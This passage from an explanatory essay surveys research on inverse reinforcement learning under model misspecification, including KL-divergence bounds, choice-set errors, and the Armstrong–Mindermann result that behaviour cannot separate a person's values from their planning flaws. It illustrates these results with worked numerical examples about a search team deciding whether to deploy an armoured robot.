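No observation model describes a person exactly. Statisticians call the mismatch misspecification, and they have long known what it does to an observer with plenty of data. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian observer with a wrong model typically becomes certain of whichever hypothesis comes closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P*\*(*a*) is the real probability of each choice and *P*_w(*a*) is the probability the model gives for someone with weight *w*, it is

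$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_w) = \sum_a P^*(a)\,\log\frac{P^*(a)}{P_w(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and positive otherwise. On average, each new choice shifts the log-odds between two weights by the difference between their divergences.

The cautious person from before (*w* = 0.8, κ = 1) thinks the chance of a threat is 0.2, not 0.7, and takes protection 40% of the time. If an observer assumes 0.7 and compares *w* = 0.3 with *w* = 0.8, the odds shift towards the wrong answer, 0.3, by an average factor of about 1.2 per visit. This drift takes a long time to show because each choice moves the odds much further: taking protection favours 0.8 by 132 to 1, and declining it favours 0.3 by 37 to 1. After 100 visits, the observer favours 0.3 in about 69% of runs, and in more than 90% of all runs it is over 99% sure of whichever value it favours. After 2,000 visits, it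 has settled on 0.3 in about 99% of runs.

The observer's confidence is a poor guide even to what the observer would conclude from another batch of data. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012 that this is a general problem with wrong models. The posterior still narrows around the best-fitting value, but its width does not necessarily match how much that value varies between data sets.

An observer who allows every *w* from 0 to 1 settles on 0.56, the best fit found earlier. At that value, the wrong model predicts exactly the observed rate of protection, so no amount of data from doors with this threat level would reveal the error.

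The seriousness of misspecification depends on how far the best-fitting values lie from the true ones when the model is only slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) says that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model guarantees mostly accurate values, but may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the values. Researchers have proved results that seem to support each possibility.

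### A small error with a large effect

Hong and colleagues proved one of each. Their negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a lever. Pick any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small. There is then a possible person whose choice probabilities stay within that tolerance of the model, measured by KL divergence, in every situation and for every set of values. The observed actions are the ones this person is most likely to take. Yet the inferred values can be wrong by at least half the width of the range of possible values. (The paper gives a somewhat larger figure, which cannot hold when the estimate falls in the middle of the range.)

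Their example has a single situation and actions *a* between 0 and 1, with reward

$$r(a;\theta) = a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$$

High actions are best when θ is near 1 and low ones when it is near 0. The observer assumes the noisy choice rule, which the real person follows unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, they overrate a tiny window of actions around one particular point, where their probability density is a billion times higher than the rule implies.

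If the window is at 0.99 and the observer sees the person choose exactly that, the observer infers that θ is near 1, when it is really near 0. With a window 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence between the person and the model is only about 0.012, but the person chooses an action inside the window about six times in 10,000. The observed action is "most likely" only in the sense that the density peaks there. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice, because it places the bias at exactly the actions in the data.

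The trick does not work in the door example, which has only two options. For the hurried person to be more likely than not to choose protection at *d* = 0.7, the divergence from the noisy choice rule at κ = 1 would have to be at least 1.76, which is not a small error.

### When the damage has a limit

The positive result of Hong and colleagues requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. For a single weight *w*, this means that its second derivative is at most −*c* everywhere, for some positive number *c*. The inferred weight ŵ then satisfies, on average over data sets,

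$$(\hat w - w)^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D(P^* \,\|\, P_w)$$

where *w* is the true weight. In problems with many situations, the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually reaches.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. The observer chooses ŵ to maximise the average log-likelihood. Since this function curves downwards at a rate of at least *c*, its value at ŵ exceeds its value at *w* by at least (*c*/2)(ŵ − *w*)². That difference equals *D*(*P*\*‖*P*_w) − *D*(*P*\*‖*P*_ŵ), which is at most *D*(*P*\*‖*P*_w). This argument only needs the assumed model to be concave. The published proof assumes the same of the person's real choice probabilities, and near the end it drops a term that it wrongly treats as a KL divergence.

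The noisy choice rule satisfies the condition at the door. The second derivative of the log-probability of either choice is −(17κ)²*p*(1 − *p*) at *d* = 0.7, where *p* is the probability of protection. But *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny for people with extreme weights, so *c* can be tiny too. At κ = 1 it is 0.013 if *w* may be anything from 0 to 1, and 2.1 if the observer already knows that *w* is between 0.3 and 0.8. The table shows the resulting limits for a cautious person who underestimates the threat slightly or severely:

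| Threat the person believes in (true value 0.7) | Divergence | Inferred *w* (true value 0.8) | Squared error | Limit, *w* from 0 to 1 | Limit, *w* from 0.3 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.0027 | 0.78 | 0.0006 | 0.41 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 0.055 | 230 | 1.4 |

A squared error can never exceed 1 here, so a limit of 230 is uninformative. For the small error, the guarantee is useful only if the observer can rule out extreme weights in advance. It also weakens quickly as people become steadier. When κ = 2 and *w* can take any value, the factor 2/*c* rises from about 150 to about 840,000.

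Strong concavity can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues explain it intuitively: once an action has become less attractive as a reward grows, it cannot become attractive again. They give a counterexample in a small navigation problem, where going up from the centre of a grid is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

The condition also fails for the reward models that language-model developers fit to human ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the log-probability of a comparison is concave in the reward gap, but it is not strongly concave in the parameters of the neural network that computes the reward. A strongly concave function has only one peak, whereas swapping two of the network's internal units gives a different set of parameters that fits equally well, because no output changes.

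### Tests of the optimistic result

Hong and colleagues ran simulations to test whether ordinary biases cause errors as limited as their bound suggests. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal or stop early at a waypoint worth 1. The observer had to infer only the goal's reward, and assumed that people chose noisily but without bias. Every move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some people underestimated this chance and headed for the goal too readily. Others discounted the future too steeply and stopped at the waypoint. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally to the divergence, with no sudden jumps.

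The pattern was the same in a version of the spacecraft-landing game where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots in this version either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft or had not finished learning to fly.

The researchers then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. Like the players that Reddy and colleagues studied, these people tended to misjudge gravity, and they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer's model acted like the imitation policy with probability α and like a near-perfect pilot otherwise. As α rose, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily.

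This evidence is reassuring but limited. At α = 1, the observer's model is the policy that generated the data, so the error was bound to become small near that value. The test shows that the error shrinks steadily along one straight path towards the true policy, but someone improving a model of real people has no such path to follow. The "human" in the test was also a network that blended ten people's flying, so it had no individual habits. The test also had only one unknown number, which limits the ways a wrong model can cause errors.

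### Mistaking bias for noise

Chan and colleagues studied larger errors and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They simulated people with each bias in their catalogue, in the small random worlds and the driving task described earlier. One observer knew each person's bias, and the other assumed that everyone followed the noisy choice rule with κ = 10. The two observers' results differed much more than the informed observer's results differed from one bias to another. In some cases, the observer who assumed noise would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

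One example uses a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A short-sighted person heads for the small reward because the larger one is beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes the person's errors are random infers that they value the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

The door shows how an inference can be worse than none. Suppose people are equally likely to have *w* = 0.3 or *w* = 0.8, all of them believe the threat is 0.2 when it is 0.7, and all have κ = 1. The observer sees one choice. The table gives its log loss, the score that Chan and colleagues used, for which lower is better:

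| Observer | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps the prior | 0.69 |
| Assumes people believe 0.7, κ = 1 | 1.11 |
| Assumes people believe 0.7, κ = 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Assumes people believe 0.4, κ = 1 | 0.61 |
| Assumes people believe 0.2, κ = 1 (correct) | 0.53 |

The second observer does badly because of the cautious people who go in unprotected. It gives the right answer a probability of only 2.6% in those cases, and log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. An observer that makes the same mistake about people's beliefs but assumes a lower κ beats the prior, because it is less confident after one choice. With more visits it also moves to the wrong answer about cautious people, but more slowly. Part of the damage that Chan and colleagues measured may therefore come from their choice of κ = 10 for the noise. They did not report a comparison with lower values.

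The observer who assumes a belief of 0.4 gets the kind of bias right but underestimates its strength. It still does better than the prior, and further visits lead it to the right weight. Similarly, in many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noise. An observer could even assume the wrong form of short-sightedness (a fixed planning horizon instead of a steep discount, or the reverse) and still do better than one that assumed noise. These results are more useful in practice, since nobody is likely to know the exact strength of a real person's bias.

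### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) imagined an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward function that reproduces a person's behaviour exactly under the assumed model. They worked out which kinds of real behaviour guarantee that this reward function is as good as the true one. To count as equally good, it had to make the same behaviour optimal or, by a stricter standard, rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

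They considered three models. In their version of the noisy choice rule, the person picks each action noisily but values it as if all later choices will be perfect. In the maximum-entropy model, the person also picks noisily, but allows for noise in later choices when valuing each action.

| Assumed model | Same optimal behaviour guaranteed if | Same ranking guaranteed if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | the model is exactly right | never |
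| Noisy choice rule | every action is possible and the most likely ones are always the best ones | the person follows the same rule, with any κ |
| Maximum entropy | no simple condition | the person follows the same model, with any level of noise |

The noisy choice rule is therefore much more forgiving than perfect choice. The person need not follow the formula, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. The cautious person who believes the threat is 0.2 does not meet this condition, because they take the better option only 40% of the time.

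Passing the test does not guarantee correct conclusions when *d* changes. Suppose a cautious person takes protection 60% of the time at *d* = 0.7, for whatever reason. An observer with κ = 1 infers a weight of 0.61. The two options tie at *w* = 0.59, so the inferred values correctly favour protection. At *d* = 0.5, however, the options tie at *w* = 0.67, so the inferred values favour going in unprotected, although the person's real weight of 0.8 still favours protection. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee correct conclusions once the effects of actions change, even if the model of the person is right.

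A wrong κ does no harm here because the observer can rescale every reward to make up for it. In the running example the weights must add up to one, so a wrong κ distorts their ratio instead. The result also assumes unlimited data, so it does not cover the overconfidence that too high a κ causes after a few choices.

None of the three models, including the noisy choice rule, tolerates any error in the discount factor or in the observer's account of what actions do. At this stage Skalse and Abate could only classify reward functions as equivalent or not. They guessed that small errors of this kind would lead to similar, though not identical, reward functions.

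### How close is close enough?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions by comparing how they rank behaviour. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposite. They proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one.

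This happens because the discount factor determines which reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a person attaches no value to being at the van. Add a reward of 890 for arriving at the van and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.89 these cancel, because 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so an observer who assumes 0.89 cannot tell whether the person's values include them. If the discount factor is really 0.9, each visit carries a net penalty of 10, which is as bad as an injury is to someone who cares only about health. A robot that adopted these values would go out of its way to avoid the van. A larger reward and penalty can make the error arbitrarily large, however close the two discount factors are.

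The same thing happens with the threat. If the person gets an extra 700 for going unprotected into an empty building and a penalty of 300 for going unprotected into an occupied one, the average effect is zero at *d* = 0.7 and a gain of 10 at *d* = 0.69.

A further theorem is that no model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards can guarantee that small errors in the observed behaviour have only small effects on the inferred values. In the door example, one person might give health a weight of 0.003 and time a weight of 0.001, while another has the opposite weights. At κ = 1 and *d* = 0.7, both care so little about the outcome that they take protection 50.3% and 49.4% of the time, respectively, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate is enough to mistake one for the other. The running example avoids this problem because its weights add up to one and the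 observer knows κ, so nobody can be almost indifferent to everything.

### Why the theorems disagree

Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a wrong discount factor, and their bound shrinks to zero as the error does. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the two results rest on different assumptions. The bound applies only when a single set of reward parameters fits best, which rules out the hidden rewards and penalties at the van. Skalse and Abate allow all possible reward functions, and one bad case is enough for their theorem. They object that a unique best fit is unusual in real problems, and that nobody has shown when strong concavity should be expected.

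An observer can rule out the bad cases by considering only simple reward functions. At the door there are two goals, health and time, and the observer inferred a weight only 0.02 too low for the cautious person who believed in a threat of 0.65. But this works only if the person's real values are among the functions considered. If they also cared about something the observer had left out, such as keeping the drone's batteries charged, the observer would have to express that concern in terms of health and time. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions, or asking what happens with high probability instead of in the worst case, might weaken their conclusions.

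They also disagree about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function and its double can be far apart by this measure even though they recommend the same actions, while two tiny reward functions can be very close and rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues chose this measure over how well a robot performs with the inferred values because some environments magnify any difference between the inferred and true values. For example, an observer who infers *w* = 0.56 instead of 0.8 makes the same squared error in every environment, but at *d* = 0.7 a robot acting on that estimate would go in unprotected, with an expected loss to the person of 3.6 per site. At *d* = 0.8, it would take protection and the person would lose nothing.

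Even where the bound applies, its constants may be too large for it to be useful. For a false belief about what actions do, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions, *R*_max the largest reward, γ the discount factor, and Δ_P the largest total error in the believed probabilities for any action. Their grids have five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, which makes the multiplier 75,000. A total error of 0.01 in the probabilities then allows a divergence of up to 750. For comparison, someone who chooses at random among five actions when the model gives one of them 99% has a divergence of only 3.2. The modest errors in their simulations are better evidence for optimism than the theorem is.

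So a slightly wrong model is fairly safe when the observer has few unknowns to estimate, can rule out strange values in advance, and uses the result in situations like those it has seen. None of the guarantees covers a flexible reward function used in new situations. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining behavioural data with other sources.

### Options the person never had

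So far the observer has known what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) drops this assumption. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

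The error enters through the denominator of the noisy choice rule. Suppose another team has taken the armoured robot, and the cautious person can only go in unprotected or wait for its return, which would take 30 units of time. Going in has an expected reward of −5.6 and waiting −6, so at κ = 1 they go in 60% of the time. A hurried person would nearly always go in. Seeing the person go in therefore favours the hurried person's value, *w* = 0.3, by only 1.7 to 1. An observer who wrongly thinks the armoured robot was available would put the ratio at 37 to 1.

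Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration on their own list of options, and a robot interpreted it using a different list. The researchers compared the robot's later performance with that of a robot that knew the person's list. Each row below averages 24 trials, and a positive number means that the error did harm:

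| Robot's list compared with the person's | Who has the best option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | both | 0.04 |
| Too long | both | −0.04 |
| Partly different | both | −0.001 |
| Too long | only the robot's list | 0.23 |
| Partly different | only the robot's list | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The large average loss in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of them 24.7. These happen when the person picks the best option on their own list and it is the worst on the robot's. The robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants, and in one case it concluded that the person was trying to spend as long as possible in the lava.

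The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the two lists turns every loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that errors about the options cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely in either order. There is no reason to expect that balance with real people. In a fifth grid, the researchers modelled a more natural mistake. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that stopped short and avoided the lava. This mistake produced a loss of 0.67.

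They suggest that a robot should err towards a long list, which makes the disastrous case less likely, but this doesn't always help. If the observer at the door adds waiting to its list but still includes the armoured robot, the evidence for *w* = 0.3 rises from 37:1 to 38:1. The harm comes from crediting the person with a good option they did not have, and adding other options does not correct that mistake.

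### Why accepted advice breaks the guarantee

The bounded rationality disuse model can be read as uncertainty about the person's options. With probability *t*, the person adopts the advice as if it were the only option, and otherwise chooses from all the options. This changes the likelihood's shape enough that Hong and colleagues' bound no longer applies.

Let *x* be κ times the difference in expected reward between the advised option and the alternative. Left alone, the person would choose the advised option with probability *p* = *e*ˣ/(1 + *e*ˣ), so

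$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,p = \frac{t+e^x}{1+e^x}$$

The second derivative of its logarithm is

$$\frac{t\,e^x}{(t+e^x)^2} - \frac{e^x}{(1+e^x)^2}$$

This is positive whenever *e*ˣ is below √*t*, which is the same as *p* being below √*t*/(1 + √*t*). In that region the log-likelihood is convex in the reward difference, and therefore in *w*, whereas the bound requires it to be strongly concave everywhere. The table gives the limits for advice to take protection at *d* = 0.7 and κ = 1:

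| Trust | Convex when *p* is below | Convex when *w* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.585 |

The hurried person is in the convex region at all three levels of trust. The acceptance rate cannot fall below *t*, so the curve flattens towards that floor as *w* decreases and bends upwards. But the log-probability of a refusal, log(1 − *t*) + log(1 − *p*), stays concave because trust only adds a constant.

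The combined likelihood of acceptances and refusals still has a single peak if the threat is the same at every site, but it can have two if the threat varies. Suppose an adviser always recommends protection. The person accepts at eight sites where *d* = 0.3 and refuses at one where *d* = 0.7, and the observer assumes κ = 1 and a constant trust of 0.5. The likelihood peaks at *w* = 0.47 and again at *w* = 0.79, and the second peak is slightly higher. If the observer assumes a trust of 0.55 instead, the second peak disappears and the best-fitting weight drops to 0.41, so an error of 0.05 in trust moves the estimate by 0.38. Removing one of the eight acceptances has much the same effect, lowering the best-fitting weight to 0.43.

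Nine choices like these are weak evidence. With a trust of 0.5, the likelihood varies by only about 20% between *w* = 0 and *w* = 0.85. An observer who keeps the whole posterior would therefore remain unsure. A method that searches for a single best-fitting reward function, such as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, would report 0.79 or 0.41 without indicating how easily it could have reported the other value.

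## Whether behaviour can reveal both the values and the flaws

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what a person values and how they go wrong, however much of it there is. An observer who doubts the model of the person therefore cannot learn it from the same choices alone.

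They call the procedure that turns values into behaviour a planner. It takes a reward function *R* and produces a policy, the person's choices in every situation. They assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly and only has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

### One policy, many explanations

Suppose the cautious person (*w* = 0.8) never makes a mistake. With the usual costs, they deploy the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat is above 0.25. Each of these pairs produces that policy:

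| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest expected reward | −0.8 × health lost − 0.2 × time lost |
| Takes the option with the lowest expected reward | 0.8 × health lost + 0.2 × time lost |
| Deploys the robot if the threat is above 0.25, whatever the reward | Any, including zero everywhere |
| Takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the 0.25 rule, 0 for breaking it |

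The person in the second row wants to be shot and to waste time, but always chooses the option that works against those wants. Noise in the choices doesn't reveal this, because under the noisy choice rule the log-odds of protection are κΔ, where Δ is the difference in expected reward, and reversing the sign of both κ and Δ leaves the product unchanged. This is true at every threat level, so watching the person search more buildings doesn't help either. The problem is worse still in the third row, which shows that any reward function fits the behaviour.

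A robot that adopted the reward function in the second row would try to get the person hurt. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to a machine that has no information about the true reward function. Whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A program that contains the true planner and the true reward function can produce the policy with one more instruction, which runs the planner on the reward function. The policy is therefore never much more complex than any pair that explains it. The last two rows of the table add only a line or two to the policy, such as "ignore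 the reward and do this", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of the true planner and reward function also takes only a line or two, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the true one.

The proof applies to programming languages in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it. Even if we count a program's running time as well as its length, preferring simpler programs still doesn't identify the true pair.

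They also conjecture that any pair we would find sensible is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that a person may change their mind, so a sensible pair must contain information that isn't in the policy. This part of the argument is only qualitative. But even if the conjecture is false, the observer still can't use simplicity to determine whether the person wants to avoid injury or to suffer it.

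### How far assumptions can go

One reply to the theorem is that it rules out inferring values without any assumptions, which no one was trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. People routinely judge each other's motives and mistakes, and their judgements often match, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and hope to find a small set that is enough to infer values from behaviour.

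The observer doesn't have to be certain of the assumptions. They can give the anti-rational explanation a prior probability of one in a million. Observing more choices will never change the odds between that explanation and the true one, because both predict exactly the same choices. But the observer can still learn which weight is most likely if the person is not anti-rational.

The running example already makes a normative assumption, that nobody wants to be hurt or delayed, because it restricts *w* to values between 0 and 1. Even under this assumption, an observer who sees protection 97.3% of the time at a threat of 0.7 could still be watching an anti-rational person with *w* = 0.38 and κ = −1. But at a threat of 0.2, that person would take protection 99.6% of the time, while the cautious person with κ = 1 would take it 40% of the time. Observing choices at the lower threat as well therefore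 lets the observer learn something about the planner with only a weak assumption about values.

False beliefs are harder to rule out. Suppose the observer knows that κ = 1 and sees the person choose protection 97.3% of the time when the threat is 0.7 and 40% of the time when it is 0.2, but doesn't know what the person believes about the threats. Any *w* from 0.68 to 0.96 then fits these choices exactly. If *w* is 0.68, the person believes the two threats are 1 and 0.41, and if *w* is 0.96, the person believes they are 0.42 and 0. More data from the same sites would not narrow the range.

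Even so, the range is enough for some decisions. At a threat of 0.7, protection is the better option for every weight in the range. At a threat of 0.3, protection is better only if *w* is above 0.77, so the observer can't tell which option is better. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this approach more generally. It treats an agent's picture of the world as only partly identifiable and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty.

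*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a broader assumption called resource rationality, that people's mistakes come from sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This would rule out the anti-rational person at the door. In Ortega and Braun's derivation of the noisy choice rule, for example, 1/κ is the utility subtracted for each unit of mental effort, so κ can't be negative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say resource rationality may avoid the problem that makes simplicity inadequate. Armstrong and Mindermann had thought it extremely difficult to use in practice, partly because it explains biases as well suited to some ancestral environment and so assumes that people's goals resemble what evolution selects for. Resource rationality also wouldn't narrow the range of 0.68 to 0.96 unless it specified which false beliefs a sensible person with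 limited information would hold.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make only weak assumptions and have a neural network learn how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That still allows the anti-rational explanation, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

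Their simulated people moved around random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type had versions with and without noise. The network performed an approximate Bellman update with adjustable parts. When some rewards were known, the researchers trained it on 7,000 such tasks, then kept it fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the behaviour in another 1,000. When none were known, they first trained the network to imitate perfect planners and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

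They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns of figures below are averages calculated from their published results:

| Observer's model of the person | People without noise | People with noise | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect choosers | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
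| Network trained on noisy choosers | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact planning calculation, no bias | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but mostly because the observer no longer had to guess whether people were noisy. An observer who already knew this and chose the matching fixed assumption would have scored 87% and 85%. Also learning the biases added nothing for people without noise. For people with noise, it added about 8 points if some rewards were known and 1 point if none were.

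The last row shows the loss from replacing exact planning with a network. For people without noise, the exact calculation scored 96%, even though it ignored the biases that most of them had. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. The table supports this only for people without noise, and they report no result for an exact calculation suited to noisy people. They expected better networks to make the approach more practical. They did not test it on real people, whose rewards they would not have known.

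### What other evidence can add

Tasks with known rewards help because the observer only has to infer the planner. Reddy and colleagues used them to learn players' false beliefs, and Ghosal and colleagues used them to fit κ. Even when people adopt the goal they are given, the observer has to assume that they plan the same way when pursuing their own goals. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. Someone who is calm in a training exercise may panic in a real search, and an observer who learned the planner from the exercise would mistake the panic for a change in values.

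In the disuse model, an observer can get *t* from a person's reported trust and then work out *p*, the chance that the person would choose the advised option if left alone. But *p* depends on beliefs and noise as well as values, and trust ratings can't separate the three. The ratings also help only if a rating of 0.6 means that the person adopts advice 60% of the time, and the experiments with volunteers gave some reason to doubt that. The observer can instead estimate *t* without ratings by varying the advice.

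Asking people what they want can settle the largest ambiguity. If someone says they would rather not be shot, that rules out the second row of the table of planners, provided the observer believes them, since an anti-rational speaker would say the opposite of what they wanted. Statements are less reliable for finding an exact weight. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people say about their own values. Asking about beliefs may work better. If the person whose weight was between 0.68 and 0.96 says the chance of a threat is 0.81 at a site where it is really 0.7, then *w* is 0.75.

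Watching the same person in different situations separates *w* from κ, as earlier examples showed. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects across environments, the inferred rewards carry over to new environments even when the observer has not fully identified those rewards. Such a proof has to take the planner as given, because the anti-rational pair fits the behaviour in every environment. The observer also has to assume that the person stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on imperfect choosers, including that of Evans and Reddy, assumes a fixed policy, and it tries to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning. Without such a method, an observer might treat a recruit's early mistakes at the door as evidence of what the recruit wants.

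A more direct approach is to look at how the person decides. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has four tens. The odds are against this, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and trust his confidence. These rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is low. Even then, we would have to trust that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents it, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

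### Detecting that no hypothesis fits

An observer who can't list every possible flaw can still test whether the model predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, which should come from different situations. For example, the cautious person thinks the chance of a threat is 0.2 at every site, and so takes protection 40% of the time everywhere. As before, an observer who assumes accurate beliefs and κ = 1, and watches only sites where the chance of a threat is 0.7, estimates *w* = 0.56 and sees nothing wrong. But at sites where the chance is 0.2, the model predicts protection 4% of the time, so the error soon becomes obvious.

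The observer might respond by estimating κ as well. The best fit to both kinds of site is then κ = 0.04 and *w* = 0. This matches both rates exactly, but it implies that a cautious person cares nothing for their health. The predictions have improved while the inferred weight has fallen from 0.56 to 0, even further from the true 0.8. The very low κ is the only remaining sign of a problem.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use that sign to test whether the robot lacks a concept of the person's goal. Their robot infers κ together with the weights, and they fix the overall size of the weights so that values of κ are comparable. If a person pursues a goal that the robot has no concept of, their behaviour looks careless under every set of weights, so the inferred κ is low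 for all of them. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot considered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights and a high κ. When they kept it away from their own bodies, κ was correctly low whatever the weights. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered.

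The same thing could happen at the door. Suppose a person ignores the threat and deploys the armoured robot only when its battery is full. If the battery is full half the time at every threat level, the inferred κ is 0. But if the battery is full at 97.3% of sites with a threat of 0.7 and 40% of sites with a threat of 0.2, the person's choices look exactly like those of someone with *w* = 0.8 and κ = 1.

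A low κ can also be a false alarm. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's measure favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore left the robot unsure, even though it had the right concept. The test was still useful in another study, where 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. When their corrections concerned something outside the robot's concepts, the version that gave less weight to corrections it could not explain well made significantly smaller errors than the version that learned from all of them. In other cases it did no worse.

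A low κ also treats mistakes as independent of each other, when people often repeat the same one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine someone who takes a slightly longer route to work four days running. If the observer knows that they just want to get to work, the noisy choice rule still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the rule to whole policies:

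$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\kappa\,J(\pi))$$

Here π is a policy and *J*(π) is its expected total reward. The person is more likely to have a policy with a higher *J*(π), and keeps the same policy throughout. The observer starts with this distribution over policies and updates it after every action.

This would make an observer at the door much more cautious. Suppose there are only two habits, always deploying the robot and never deploying it. People settle on one by the noisy choice rule with κ = 1, based on the expected reward at a single site with a threat of 0.7. Someone goes in unprotected ten times. If the choices were independent, they would favour *w* = 0.3 over *w* = 0.8 by about 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1, but if one habit explains all ten, the ratio is only 37 to 1.

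Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Although the reward was known, the noisy choice rule predicted players' moves no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The new model adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes and did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the noisy choice rule can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't reveal the reward when it is unknown. They expect their own model to infer unknown rewards better, but leave testing this to future work.

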